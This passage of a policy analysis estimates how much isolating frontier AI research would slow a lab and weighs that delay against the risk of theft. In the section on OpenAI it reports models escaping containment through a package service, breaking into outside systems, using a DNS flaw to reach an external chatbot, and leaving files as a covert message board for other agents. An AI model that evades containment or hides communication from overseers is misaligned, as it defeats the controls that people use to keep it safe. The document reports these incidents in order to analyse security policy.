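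By 2023 the weapons laboratories faced a growing number of barriers to working with foreign scientists, according to a National Academies committee, including DOE orders that restricted international collaborations and the hiring of foreign nationals and visits by them. The committee accepted that the laboratories had to protect sensitive information, but warned that they might not find the best person for a job if they did not weigh this against the risk of missing talent. It recommended that NNSA develop a deliberate strategy for attracting people from abroad.

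The committee did not count the visits that never took place or the candidates the laboratories turned away, so the size of the loss is unknown. Foreign nationals could not have used the classified machines, because a Q clearance requires US citizenship. The barriers therefore mainly affect the laboratories' open research. Hamre thought classified science had come to depend on that research for new ideas.

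Classified results also have fewer critics, because clearance and need-to-know rules exclude most university physicists. Having two design laboratories helps, since a cleared designer at Livermore can check work from Los Alamos. If only one AI company isolated itself, no other company would have access to its secrets, so its own staff would have to do all the checking.

### Scientists cut off by a war

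When the First World War began, scientists suddenly lost contact with many of their foreign colleagues. Science split into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Journals from the other side arrived very late, and organizers canceled international conferences or limited them to one camp. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), the economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger used this break to estimate how much scientists depended on research from abroad.

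After 1914, the share of scientists' references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to references to research from home. References to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall similarly, so the scientists were probably unaware of the new work and not just refusing to cite it. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike, which suggests that their research was diverging.

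The study then compared fields that had depended on enemy research to different degrees. Before the war, work from the enemy camp, mostly Germany, made up 32 percent of American biochemists' references to leading research, but only 6 percent of American biologists'. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so a larger fall in the biochemists' output would point to the loss of German research. The full sample covered 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and the papers they published in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930.

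In simplified form, their model was:

change in a scientist's output after 1914 = β × (the field's prewar reliance on the enemy camp's best research)

The full model controlled for each scientist's usual output and for years that were good or bad for everyone. Reliance is measured as a share of references, and output in standard deviations. When "best research" meant the most-cited 1 percent of papers, β was −1.73, so output fell by an extra 0.17 standard deviations in a field with 10 percentage points more reliance. β was −0.78 for the top 3 percent of papers and −0.38 for the top 5 percent.

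By this estimate, American biochemists published 33 percent less than they would have if they had relied on enemy research as little as the biologists did. Italian physicists, who had relied on it unusually heavily, published 55 percent less than they would have if they had relied only on leading work from home. The margin of error is wide, with a range of about 9 to 57 percent for the biochemists based on the published standard error.

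Iaria and colleagues tested several other ways the war could have reduced output. The result held when they compared the same field across countries in one camp and when they allowed for combat and deaths in each country. It also held when they left out chemists, who did much of the weapons work, and when they counted only papers in journals from the scientist's own camp. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusually large numbers.

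Output fell 5 to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, among the more productive half of scientists in the sample as among the other half. Part of this difference arises because the output of scientists who publish little can't decline by much, but it is a bad sign for an AI lab that depends on a few exceptional researchers. In 1930, there was still a gap between fields that had relied on enemy research and fields that had not.

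An isolated lab would probably lose much less than these scientists did, because weekly deliveries would let it read public papers only about a week late. It would still lose conversations, conferences and early news of unpublished results, and the study cannot separate the effect of losing these from the effect of losing journals. Companies keep some of the best AI research secret, so it never appears in papers and instead spreads when researchers talk or change jobs.

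### Inventions kept secret

Secrecy also affects people who would have built on the hidden work. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies this effect using American patents. During the Second World War, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in every 25 filed. It lifted almost all the orders on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay hidden for five years, and one from mid-1945 for only a few months.

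Officials kept secret the inventions that mattered to the war, and later patents cited these more often than ordinary ones, so simply comparing secret and open patents would make secrecy look beneficial. To avoid this, Gross measured how the gap between secret and open patents in the same field changed with the filing year. Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then it faded. Gross concluded that long secrecy had prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that the hidden work was not permanently lost to other inventors.

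Companies also moved away from fields where they had received secrecy orders. Gross compared firms' patenting after the war with their own record in the early 1930s. A firm whose wartime applications in a field had all been made secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than one with almost no secret applications. For firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the gap was 67 points. These firms had lost the chance to sell their inventions, at least for a time. An isolated AI company could still sell products based on its research, so it would have less reason to abandon a field.

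Firms that held contracts with the government's wartime research office showed no detectable loss in either test. They had a customer for secret inventions and could ask permission to share them with other trusted people. The weapons laboratories resemble these contractors more than they resemble the other firms. A closed group can apparently keep building on its secrets if its members can tell one another about them, although the estimates for contractors are too imprecise to rule out a modest loss.

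The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended. But Gross could not determine whether the policy reduced invention across the whole economy, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war.

| Group | Access to outside research | Outsiders' access to its research |
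|---|---|---|
| Scientists in the warring camps after 1914 | Late or none from the enemy camp | Late or none for the enemy camp |
| Firms with secret wartime patents | Everything except other firms' secrets | None to the secret inventions |
| Weapons laboratories | Everything public | Only the unclassified part |
| Fully isolated AI lab | Everything public, after screening | Only what the company releases |

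Neither study covers a group that, like a weapons laboratory or an isolated AI lab, can read everything public but reveals little. The wartime scientists lost more than such a lab would. The patent data mainly concern harm to outsiders, which an AI company might not mind if the outsiders were its competitors.

### Compartments inside a company

The studies apply more directly to a company that divides its research into compartments. Suppose an AI company puts 1,000 researchers into ten sealed groups of 100. Each group would see about a tenth of the company's work and could not read about the rest, because the company would not publish it. The groups would be cut off from each other roughly as scientists in enemy countries were in 1915. If one experiment in ten repeated something that had already failed in another group, the company would waste a tenth of the computing power it used for experiments.

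Estimates by Iaria and colleagues suggest that the company could avoid much of the loss by sharing its most important results with everyone on staff and restricting the rest, since scientists lost most when they could not see the very best papers. But a thief would want those results most, so the company would have the inconvenience of compartments without much of the protection.

An AI company could instead let researchers ask for access to a particular result, as the wartime contractors could. An inventor who wanted to share a secret patent application had to petition the Patent Office, state the purpose and vouch for the people who would see it. An AI company could answer such a request in an hour, but researchers cannot ask for a result they do not know exists. A list of project titles open to all staff would help, though the titles alone might reveal which ideas the company considered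 promising.

### Hiring at the weapons laboratories

In 2000, Baker and Hamilton heard that Los Alamos was losing its computing scientists because of security. Recent figures for the whole nuclear weapons complex are less alarming. GAO's *Improvements Needed for Overseeing Contractor Workforce Recruitment and Retention Efforts* (2024) covered six contractors that run seven NNSA sites, including the three weapons laboratories, and employ about 55,000 people. The sites that set staffing targets filled at least 93 percent of planned positions in every year reviewed between fiscal 2018 and 2022, and most filled all or nearly all of them.

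Candidates accepted 80 to 93 percent of job offers. Between 5.3 and a little over 12 percent of employees left each year, a rate similar to the federal government's. Retirements made up a quarter to more than half of the departures. The departure rate rose in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans quit their jobs, and fell to about 8 percent in fiscal 2023.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a severe staff shortage caused by secrecy, but they do not rule out a loss of quality. The contractors set their own targets and can change them during the year. A manager may have filled a position with a third choice, and the totals combine scientists with technicians and factory workers. The contractors told GAO that some science and engineering jobs were among the hardest to fill.

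They gave several reasons for their difficulties, and secrecy accounts for only some of them.

| Difficulty | Evidence in GAO's audit | Role of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | All six contractors raised it; private firms can offer stock and larger bonuses | None |
| Location | Two contractors mentioned remote sites or high living costs | Small |
| Less remote work | Two contractors raised it | Part of the cause, since some classified work must happen on site |
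| Few experienced candidates | Four contractors raised it for critical jobs above entry level | Part of the cause, since people learn many of the skills only inside the weapons complex |
| Slow hiring | Contractors listed it among the reasons candidates decline offers | Unknown, because NNSA does not collect hiring times |
| Citizenship | Only US citizens can get the clearance for weapons work | Nearly all |

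Pay is probably the largest obstacle to recruiting computing staff. The National Academies quoted a 2020 DOE report saying that a strong new computer science graduate could regularly earn more than $300,000 a year at one of the largest internet companies, and a principal engineer could earn seven figures, many times what the national laboratories paid. AI companies already pay such salaries and could still do so if they isolated their research.

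NNSA allowed a pay raise in mid-2022 to improve retention. Its officials credited the raise with reducing departures from over 10 percent to about 8 percent the following year. But departures also fell in industry and the rest of government, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

Slow approvals are another problem that has little to do with secrecy. One contractor said NNSA could take three to six months to decide on a change to pay or benefits. NNSA officials said they aimed for 60 days, but the agency did not keep track. NNSA is also short of staff. GAO's companion audit of the agency's roughly 1,800 federal employees, *Actions to Recruit and Retain Federal Staff Could Be Improved* (2024), found that NNSA planned to request funding for about 200 fewer positions than a 2020 study had recommended.

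Between 7 and 20 percent of the people the contractors chose turned down the job. The share lost to the clearance process must be lower, since candidates also gave other reasons. But these figures leave out people who never applied, including those who knew they were ineligible.

The supply of suitable graduates was shrinking for other reasons too. The National Academies reported that the share of new American computer science doctorates in AI and machine learning rose from 14.2 percent in 2010 to 23 percent in 2019, while the shares in scientific computing and software engineering fell. Few US citizens were entering graduate programs in science and engineering, and a growing fraction of computer science doctorates went to international students. The growth of AI as a specialty would help an AI company recruit, but a citizens-only hiring rule would exclude many of the new graduates.

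The committee also blamed problems with the work itself. Researchers often complained that they had too many projects and too many funding sources. A large program to build software for the fastest supercomputers was due to end in 2024, and uncertainty about what would replace it made it harder to keep people. These complaints resemble those of the Los Alamos code teams in 2015 and have little to do with secrecy.

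### Waiting for a clearance

DOE's Q clearance is roughly equivalent to a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in government, and its lower L clearance to Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). DOE took an average of 96 days to process a new Secret-level case in the first three months of 2025, down from 101 in the previous quarter. The most recent detailed figures for new Q-level cases are from fiscal 2024, when ClearanceJobs reported 144 to 174 days for the fastest 90 percent of cases. The slowest 10 percent took longer.

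Published waits elsewhere in government are longer. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* reports a government-wide average of 205 days for a new Top Secret clearance, again for the fastest 90 percent. ClearanceJobs reported 243 days for defense contractors in 2026, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision that followed.

| Group | Days for Secret or L | Days for Top Secret or Q |
|---|---|---|
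| DOE, fiscal 2024, fastest 90 percent | 82–98 | 144–174 |
| Whole government, early fiscal 2026, fastest 90 percent | 92 | 205 |
| Defense contractors, 2026 | 197 | 243 |

The older figures are probably too low. GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Significant Data Reliability Issues That Impact Oversight* (2025) checked clearance data from seven agencies, including DOE. It found that 86 percent of the timeliness figures were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that the agencies stopped using for data from fiscal 2025 onward. Much of the data that Congress and the public saw for 2020 to 2024 understated the waits. If DOE's waits for 2024 were a fifth longer than reported, a new Q clearance took about 173 to 209 days.

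DOE took even longer, 239 days, to reinvestigate people who already held a Top Secret-level clearance. But a DOE official told a government advisory committee on industrial security that the department no longer reinvestigates everyone on a fixed schedule (NISPPAC, 2026). It monitors records continuously and opens a new investigation only when something raises a question. The 239-day figure is therefore a poor guide to what most employees go through after their first clearance.

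New scientists can do useful work on the unclassified machines while they wait for clearances. The National Academies attributed the slow start in laboratory jobs both to clearances and to the need for expertise in several disciplines, so some of the wait overlaps with training that newcomers would need anyway.

In a normal year, a laboratory of stable size loses little output to clearance delays. If it replaces 8 percent of its scientists each year, and each newcomer works at half effectiveness for six months because of the missing clearance, it loses about 2 percent of its output, or about ten minutes of every working day. If the newcomers could do no work during those six months, it would lose 4 percent.

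A fast-growing AI company would lose more. If it doubled its staff every year and every recruit waited six months for access to the isolated network, 29 percent of its employees would be waiting at any time. At 10 percent growth a year, the share would be about 5 percent. Both figures leave out replacements for people who leave. The newcomers could work on weaker models or products on the company's connected side, but it would have hired many of them to work on its best models.

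The wait for vetting is easier to manage for existing employees. The company could vet them while they kept working on an open network, then isolate once most had passed. This is another advantage of planning, because a company that isolated in an emergency would have to either admit people it had not vetted or stop their work.

### How far an AI company's pool would shrink

A citizenship requirement would probably exclude far more researchers than vetting would. Thiergart says that many of the AI companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Figures on where researchers were born or studied don't reliably show how many would be excluded, because some immigrants have become citizens.

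Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers sets up its own vetting, 10 percent of the researchers refuse to take part, and 2 percent of the rest fail. The refusal rate is a guess. The failure rate comes from the head of the Defense Department's hearings office, who told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. The table shows how many researchers remain under private vetting alone and with a citizenship rule added.

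| Share who are not US citizens | Left after private vetting | Left after vetting and a citizenship rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 882 | 617 |
| 50 percent | 882 | 441 |
| 70 percent | 882 | 265 |

The private vetting column is probably too optimistic. People who apply for a government clearance usually expect to get one, while a company would be vetting people who never planned to do secret work. Investigators might also worry more about employees with close family in a hostile country. If half the researchers were foreign nationals and 20 percent of those who agreed to vetting failed, the company would keep about 801 people, still far more than the 441 left under a citizenship rule.

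Private vetting may also catch fewer spies, because government investigators can consult records that a company cannot see. A company could seek the government's help without accepting a citizenship rule, for example by asking it to vet permanent residents or citizens of allied countries, but the government would have to agree.

If the company can replace the researchers it loses, it loses a smaller share of its output than of its researchers. If foreign nationals make up a share *f* of its researchers, and their replacements are on average *q* times as productive, the company loses a fraction *f*(1 − *q*) of its output. With *f* at 50 percent, the loss is 10 percent if *q* is 0.8 and 25 percent if *q* is 0.5. Replacements would be hard to find if several AI companies adopted the rule and competed for the same citizens.

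The loss would also be smaller if computing power were the main limit on research, because the remaining researchers could use the chips of those who left. A company that isolated itself after its models began doing most of the research would depend less on recruits, since models do not need security clearances.

Competitors, including foreign ones, could still hire the excluded researchers. The National Academies noted that China's Thousand Talents Plan, which offers scientists money to move there, had attracted more than 7,000 people in about a decade. A citizenship rule meant to keep secrets from China could lead some of the people who know those secrets to work for a Chinese employer.

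A company could avoid most of this loss by applying the strictest vetting only to people who handle model weights. If 50 of its 1,000 researchers needed that access, it could fill those jobs with citizens even in the table's worst case, where 265 would remain. The other 950 could go through private vetting and keep working on experiments. But the SL5 draft's Red Zone rules, read literally, would require the strictest vetting, or a constant escort, for everyone on the isolated network. If that vetting eventually required a government clearance, nearly the whole research staff would need to be citizens.

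## How large a capability penalty an AI lab would accept

A lab deciding whether to isolate its research has to estimate how many months slower procedures, older tools and missing staff would set it back, then judge whether protection from theft is worth that delay. It can't take that estimate directly from the weapons laboratories' record, because isolation would hinder AI research less than weapons research in some respects and more in others.

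### What carries over from the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories' daily routine carries over best to an isolated AI lab. Whatever they are studying, researchers on any isolated network wait for deliveries, get files reviewed on the way out and go to an approved room to work. Security crises probably carry over too, since AI lab employees could also lose an encrypted drive and be afraid to admit it.

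| | Weapons laboratories | AI lab in full isolation | Effect on the AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | No private competitor, and the government pays for late work | Several companies releasing models of similar strength | A lost month costs more |
| Tools | Wait for outside suppliers | Makes its own AI models | Smaller loss |
| Computing power | Limits the largest simulations | Limits most research, from small experiments to training runs | Lost staff time may matter less |
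| An open side | Scientists can develop and test code there | None for its best models | Larger loss |
| Staff | Already US citizens with clearances | Many foreign nationals | Larger loss if the government does the vetting |

Competition affects the harm from each lost month more than the number of months a lab loses. Los Alamos's funding continued while it caught up after the 2004 stand-down, mostly by using up slack in its schedules and dropping less important tests. An AI company that releases a model two months late may lose customers to a competitor that released on time.

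The other differences do affect the number of months, some raising it and others lowering it. A simple model helps show which matter most.

### From lost labor to lost months

Let *d* be the share of effective research labor that isolation removes, including losses from procedures, worse tools, and researchers who leave or never join. No study has measured *d* for an AI lab or a weapons laboratory, so every value here is illustrative.

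Earlier examples give a rough range for *d*. A well-prepared lab might lose 2 percent of its labor to procedures, 5 percent to slightly older tools and 2 percent to slow vetting. Multiplying what remains after each loss gives 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.91, so *d* is about 9 percent. A badly prepared lab might lose 12 percent to procedures, 20 percent to tools and 25 percent to a citizenship rule, which makes *d* about 47 percent.

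Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and an air gap does not make chips slower. A standard formula from economics combines the two:

speed of algorithmic progress = (labor)^*a* × (experiment compute)^(1 − *a*)

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how strongly progress depends on labor. If isolation removes a share *d* of the labor and leaves compute unchanged, compute cancels out, and progress runs at (1 − *d*)^*a* of its former speed. If *d* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.5, that is the square root of 0.7, or about 0.84. The lab then loses about 16 percent of a year's algorithmic progress, or about two months.

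| Labor lost | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.4 months | 0.6 months | 0.9 months |
| 30 percent | 1.2 months | 2.0 months | 2.7 months |
| 50 percent | 2.3 months | 3.5 months | 4.6 months |

The table shows the months of algorithmic progress lost per year of isolation. The overall penalty is smaller because models also improve when a lab trains them with more computing power. By RAND's growth figures, algorithms account for about 40 percent of the annual gain. If computing power keeps growing as before, the penalty falls from two months to 0.8 months a year in the central case, and to 1.9 months in the worst case.

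The 40 percent share may be out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base the algorithmic part on language models from 2012 to 2023, for which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If algorithms now contribute as much as computing power, the central case is a loss of one month a year.

The move also causes the one-off delay estimated earlier, about 1.2 months if the switch is well prepared and three if it is badly prepared. The next table adds this delay to the effect of two years of slower research afterwards, with *a* at 0.5 and computing power still growing at its old rate.

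| Labor lost | Two years of slower research | With a well-prepared move | With a badly prepared move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.5 months | 1.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 30 percent | 1.6 months | 2.8 months | 4.6 months |
| 50 percent | 2.9 months | 4.1 months | 5.9 months |

In every row, a badly prepared move sets research back more than two years of daily friction does. This result supports the SL5 Task Force's emphasis on preparation, but it depends on how much progress would slow during the move, which is as uncertain as *d*.

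The assumption about computing power matters even more. If a shortage of chips with the right security features cut the annual growth of the lab's computing power from fivefold to fourfold, the lab would lose another month every year, more than it loses in the central case from having 30 percent less labor. If it had to leave half its chips out of its main training run because they were at a second site, it would immediately fall about three months behind. A lab worried about its penalty should therefore examine its data centers before the time researchers spend waiting for files.

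### When people and chips cannot replace each other

The formula above assumes that a lab can partly make up for lost labor by running more experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and in this formula it equals one. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks, so an extra driver without a truck is useless.

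For a lab that starts with labor and compute in balance, the elasticity makes little difference unless it is near zero. With *a* at 0.5, losing 30 percent of its labor sets the lab back 1.8 months of algorithmic progress a year if the two inputs are perfect substitutes and 2.1 months if the elasticity is 0.5. As the elasticity approaches zero, the loss rises to 3.6 months.

It makes a large difference once the balance shifts. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the formula becomes:

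speed = 1 ÷ (0.5/labor + 0.5/compute)

Labor and compute are measured here relative to their balanced levels. Suppose AI agents multiply a lab's research labor by five while its compute stays the same. Labor is then plentiful and the lab is mostly waiting for chips, so isolation hurts much less.

| Starting position | Months lost a year, elasticity 0.5 | Months lost a year, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
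| Labor and compute in balance | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Five times the labor | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Five times the compute | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The evidence on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is thin. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that labor and compute were substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that accounted for experiments needing more chips as the best models grow. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle which version is right.

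Google DeepMind's experience is some evidence that compute limits AI progress more than labor does. In October 2026 the lab said its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. If so much extra coding labor had little effect, losing some labor might also have little effect.

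But about 88 percent of the lab's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Human judgment may always have been the scarce input, and isolation would remove some of it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, also gave a different account in an interview published in late November, saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

OpenAI is short of chips as well. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of its Astra model had led the company to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The shortage was of chips for serving customers, but a connected company can move chips between customers and research as demand changes. An isolated lab could not do this quickly, because machines on its closed network can't serve the public.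 If a tenth of its chips sat idle as a result, it would fall about two weeks behind.

A lab whose agents do most of the work would therefore lose less from having fewer or slower people, provided the agents run inside the air gap. It would become more sensitive to anything that wastes chips, including agents waiting for a delivery.

### Measured against the lead over rivals

How much a penalty of two or three months matters to a lab depends largely on how far ahead it is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The central case's slowdown of 0.8 months a year would take more than eight years to use up that lead. A well-prepared move and two years of that slowdown would together use up 2.8 of the seven months.

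In a bad case, a lab would lose 50 percent of its labor, move in a hurry and be able to use only one of two data centers for its main training run. It would end up almost nine months behind where it would otherwise have been, and a Chinese rival trailing by the usual gap would have overtaken it.

The leading American companies are probably closer to one another in capability than to their Chinese rivals, and their order changes with each release. They treat even short delays as serious. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "A six-week delay is very substantial". In the central case, a lab would fall six weeks behind in about 21 months, not counting the delay from the move.

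The same capability penalty could seem tolerable to a government concerned with the American lead over China but alarming to a company concerned with its domestic competitors. The company would be most reluctant to isolate alone, since those competitors would not be slowed.

### When paying makes sense

Theft also costs a lab part of its lead, and it can happen overnight. Let *p* be the amount by which isolation cuts the yearly chance of a successful theft, *G* the months of lead that a theft would cost, and *D* the months that isolation costs each year. If a month of lead is worth the same in either case, a lab gains from isolation when

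*p* × *G* > *D*

Suppose a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead. With *D* at 0.8 months, isolation is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 11 percentage points. Including the time lost to a well-prepared move, spread over two years, raises *D* to 1.4 months and the threshold to 20 points, equivalent to a cut from 25 percent to 5 percent. If the move is badly prepared, the threshold is 33 points.

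Nobody knows the real chance of theft. Given the gaps that security reviewers have found at OpenAI and Anthropic, a determined state might have a good chance of success now. But *p* is how much isolation reduces that chance, and an air gap does little to stop an employee from selling what he knows. If isolation lowers a lab's chance of theft from 40 percent to 30 percent, *p* is only ten percentage points.

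The size of *G* depends on who the thief is and what he takes. Stolen weights let a thief catch up at once, but he falls behind again when the lab trains its next model, unless he has learned how to build one himself. If the lab steadily regained its lead over the following year, its average loss would be about three and a half months instead of seven, and the threshold for a well-prepared move would rise from 20 points to 40.

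However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them, and they warn that stolen insights could save an adversary years. By RAND's figures, a full year of algorithmic gains is worth about five months of total progress to someone who had none of them. A thief who already knew half of them from published papers would gain less.

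A company also doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. If a hostile state used a stolen model to attack power grids or hospitals, other people would suffer most of the damage. Suppose the company had to pay for that damage and valued it at another seven months of lead. The threshold for a well-prepared move would then fall from 20 points to ten. So a company could serve its own interests by refusing a level of security that the public would want it to have. Governments therefore have a reason to pay some of the cost of that security or to require it, as they already do at the weapons laboratories.

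The formula leaves out the sales revenue that a lab would lose by isolating its best models. It also treats each month as equally valuable, which would be wrong if a small lead at the right moment let one lab automate its research before anybody else. Theft and delay would then both do more harm, so this possibility alone wouldn't settle whether a lab should isolate its models.

### What OpenAI has accepted

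OpenAI has gone furthest in public, though mainly to keep its own models from getting out. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the model broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face.

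The model reached the internet through an internal service that OpenAI used to bring in software packages. It also wrote files there that agents in supposedly separate environments could use as a message board. An isolated lab would depend on a similar service, a package mirror, to keep its software current. The lab would have to screen what comes in and also make sure that nothing inside could use the mirror to get out.

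A two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed in August. When OpenAI began moving the paused work into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research, so capabilities work probably waited longest.

The second pause began on September 20, after an agent on a training task that involved searching found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person started checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it added blocks in two independent layers.

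The two pauses lasted a total of 25 days. If all progress had stopped on those days, OpenAI would have fallen 0.8 months behind, the same delay that a year of isolation causes in the central case. The pauses alone cost less progress than that, because much other work continued. But some work stayed on hold for longer, and counting it, OpenAI gave up more than 0.8 months of progress.

OpenAI still trains its frontier models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages, only one of which resembles isolation.

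| Stage | Connection to the outside | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including training | No live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's own staff | Internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | The model's own alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers and whatever they connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

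Under full isolation, the second stage would also have to take place on the closed network, so staff could no longer give a model both the company's source code and a connection to the web. OpenAI has kept that connection even though, as 日本時事新聞 reported, it calls the move to internal use a major change in risk. The most useful internal work apparently depends on the connection, or at least OpenAI has judged that monitoring is enough.

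If the 20 percent overhead that OpenAI reported for monitoring applied to all of a lab's computing, it would cause a one-time delay of about 0.8 months. The actual delay for OpenAI is shorter because the overhead applies to only part of its computing. OpenAI has now accepted a penalty of roughly this size for safety, which suggests that a leading lab might accept a delay of a few weeks.

OpenAI has described the total cost only in words. In August it wrote of great cost and delays to its research. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Neither statement gives the delay in months, and no lab appears to have published such a figure for any security measure.

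Anthropic's six weeks is the closest example of a lab accepting such a penalty, but it was a delay to an AI model and was not caused by an air gap. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin. If they had all come from a group of 1,000 capability researchers, *d* would be 10 percent, and under the model above the lab would lose about a week of progress a year.

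### Commitments that depend on rivals

Most leading labs had promised some restraint before any of this happened. The policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* share commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the lab has suitable protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI decided in August that Astra might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks, so the promise has already had a practical effect.

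The promises are conditional. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends some measures for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them. These conditions let a lab avoid a penalty that its competitors refuse to share, but they also mean that the least careful competitor influences how secure the others are.

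There is a sound argument for a lab to isolate only if the others do too. Suppose three labs have equally good models, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of a theft in a given year. The chance that a hostile state gets at least one of the models is 49 percent. If one lab isolates and cuts its chance to 5 percent, the total falls only to 39 percent, because the state can still steal from the other two. If all three isolate, it falls to 14 percent. A lab that isolates alone takes the full capability penalty but gives the public less than a third of the protection that all three could provide.

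When just one lab isolates its training, it protects its lead only if its models are clearly better than those a thief could steal elsewhere. Isolation by a single company therefore makes the most sense for one that is well ahead, which also has the most room to slow down.

Some of the companies would like to coordinate. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival labs, according to Siddiqui, who thought consensus might be difficult. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, partly so that cautious labs are not left behind. Constantin pointed out that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that didn't comply. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Both companies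 are asking for general rules on the pace of development, and neither set of proposals would require an air gap.

Governments could impose security rules more directly. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven existing systems for enforcing security in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on interviews with experts from government and industry. It finds that the bodies behind these systems created them because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. It then compares four options for AI.

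| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorization for companies that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification that the industry runs | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment and did not estimate the burden in money or time. Mitch and colleagues say the first option has the greatest potential to defend against hostile states, which is what SL5 is for. They also warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness.

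A rule that covered every American lab would remove most of the disadvantage against domestic competitors. Each lab would still progress more slowly than it could have without the rule, and would lose some of its lead over foreign labs that the rule didn't cover. In the central case, the loss is 2.8 months of a lead of about seven months. Whether a government would accept that loss depends on how much of the lead it expects to lose to theft without the rule, and on whether the labs could prepare for the move to isolated training before the rule took effect.
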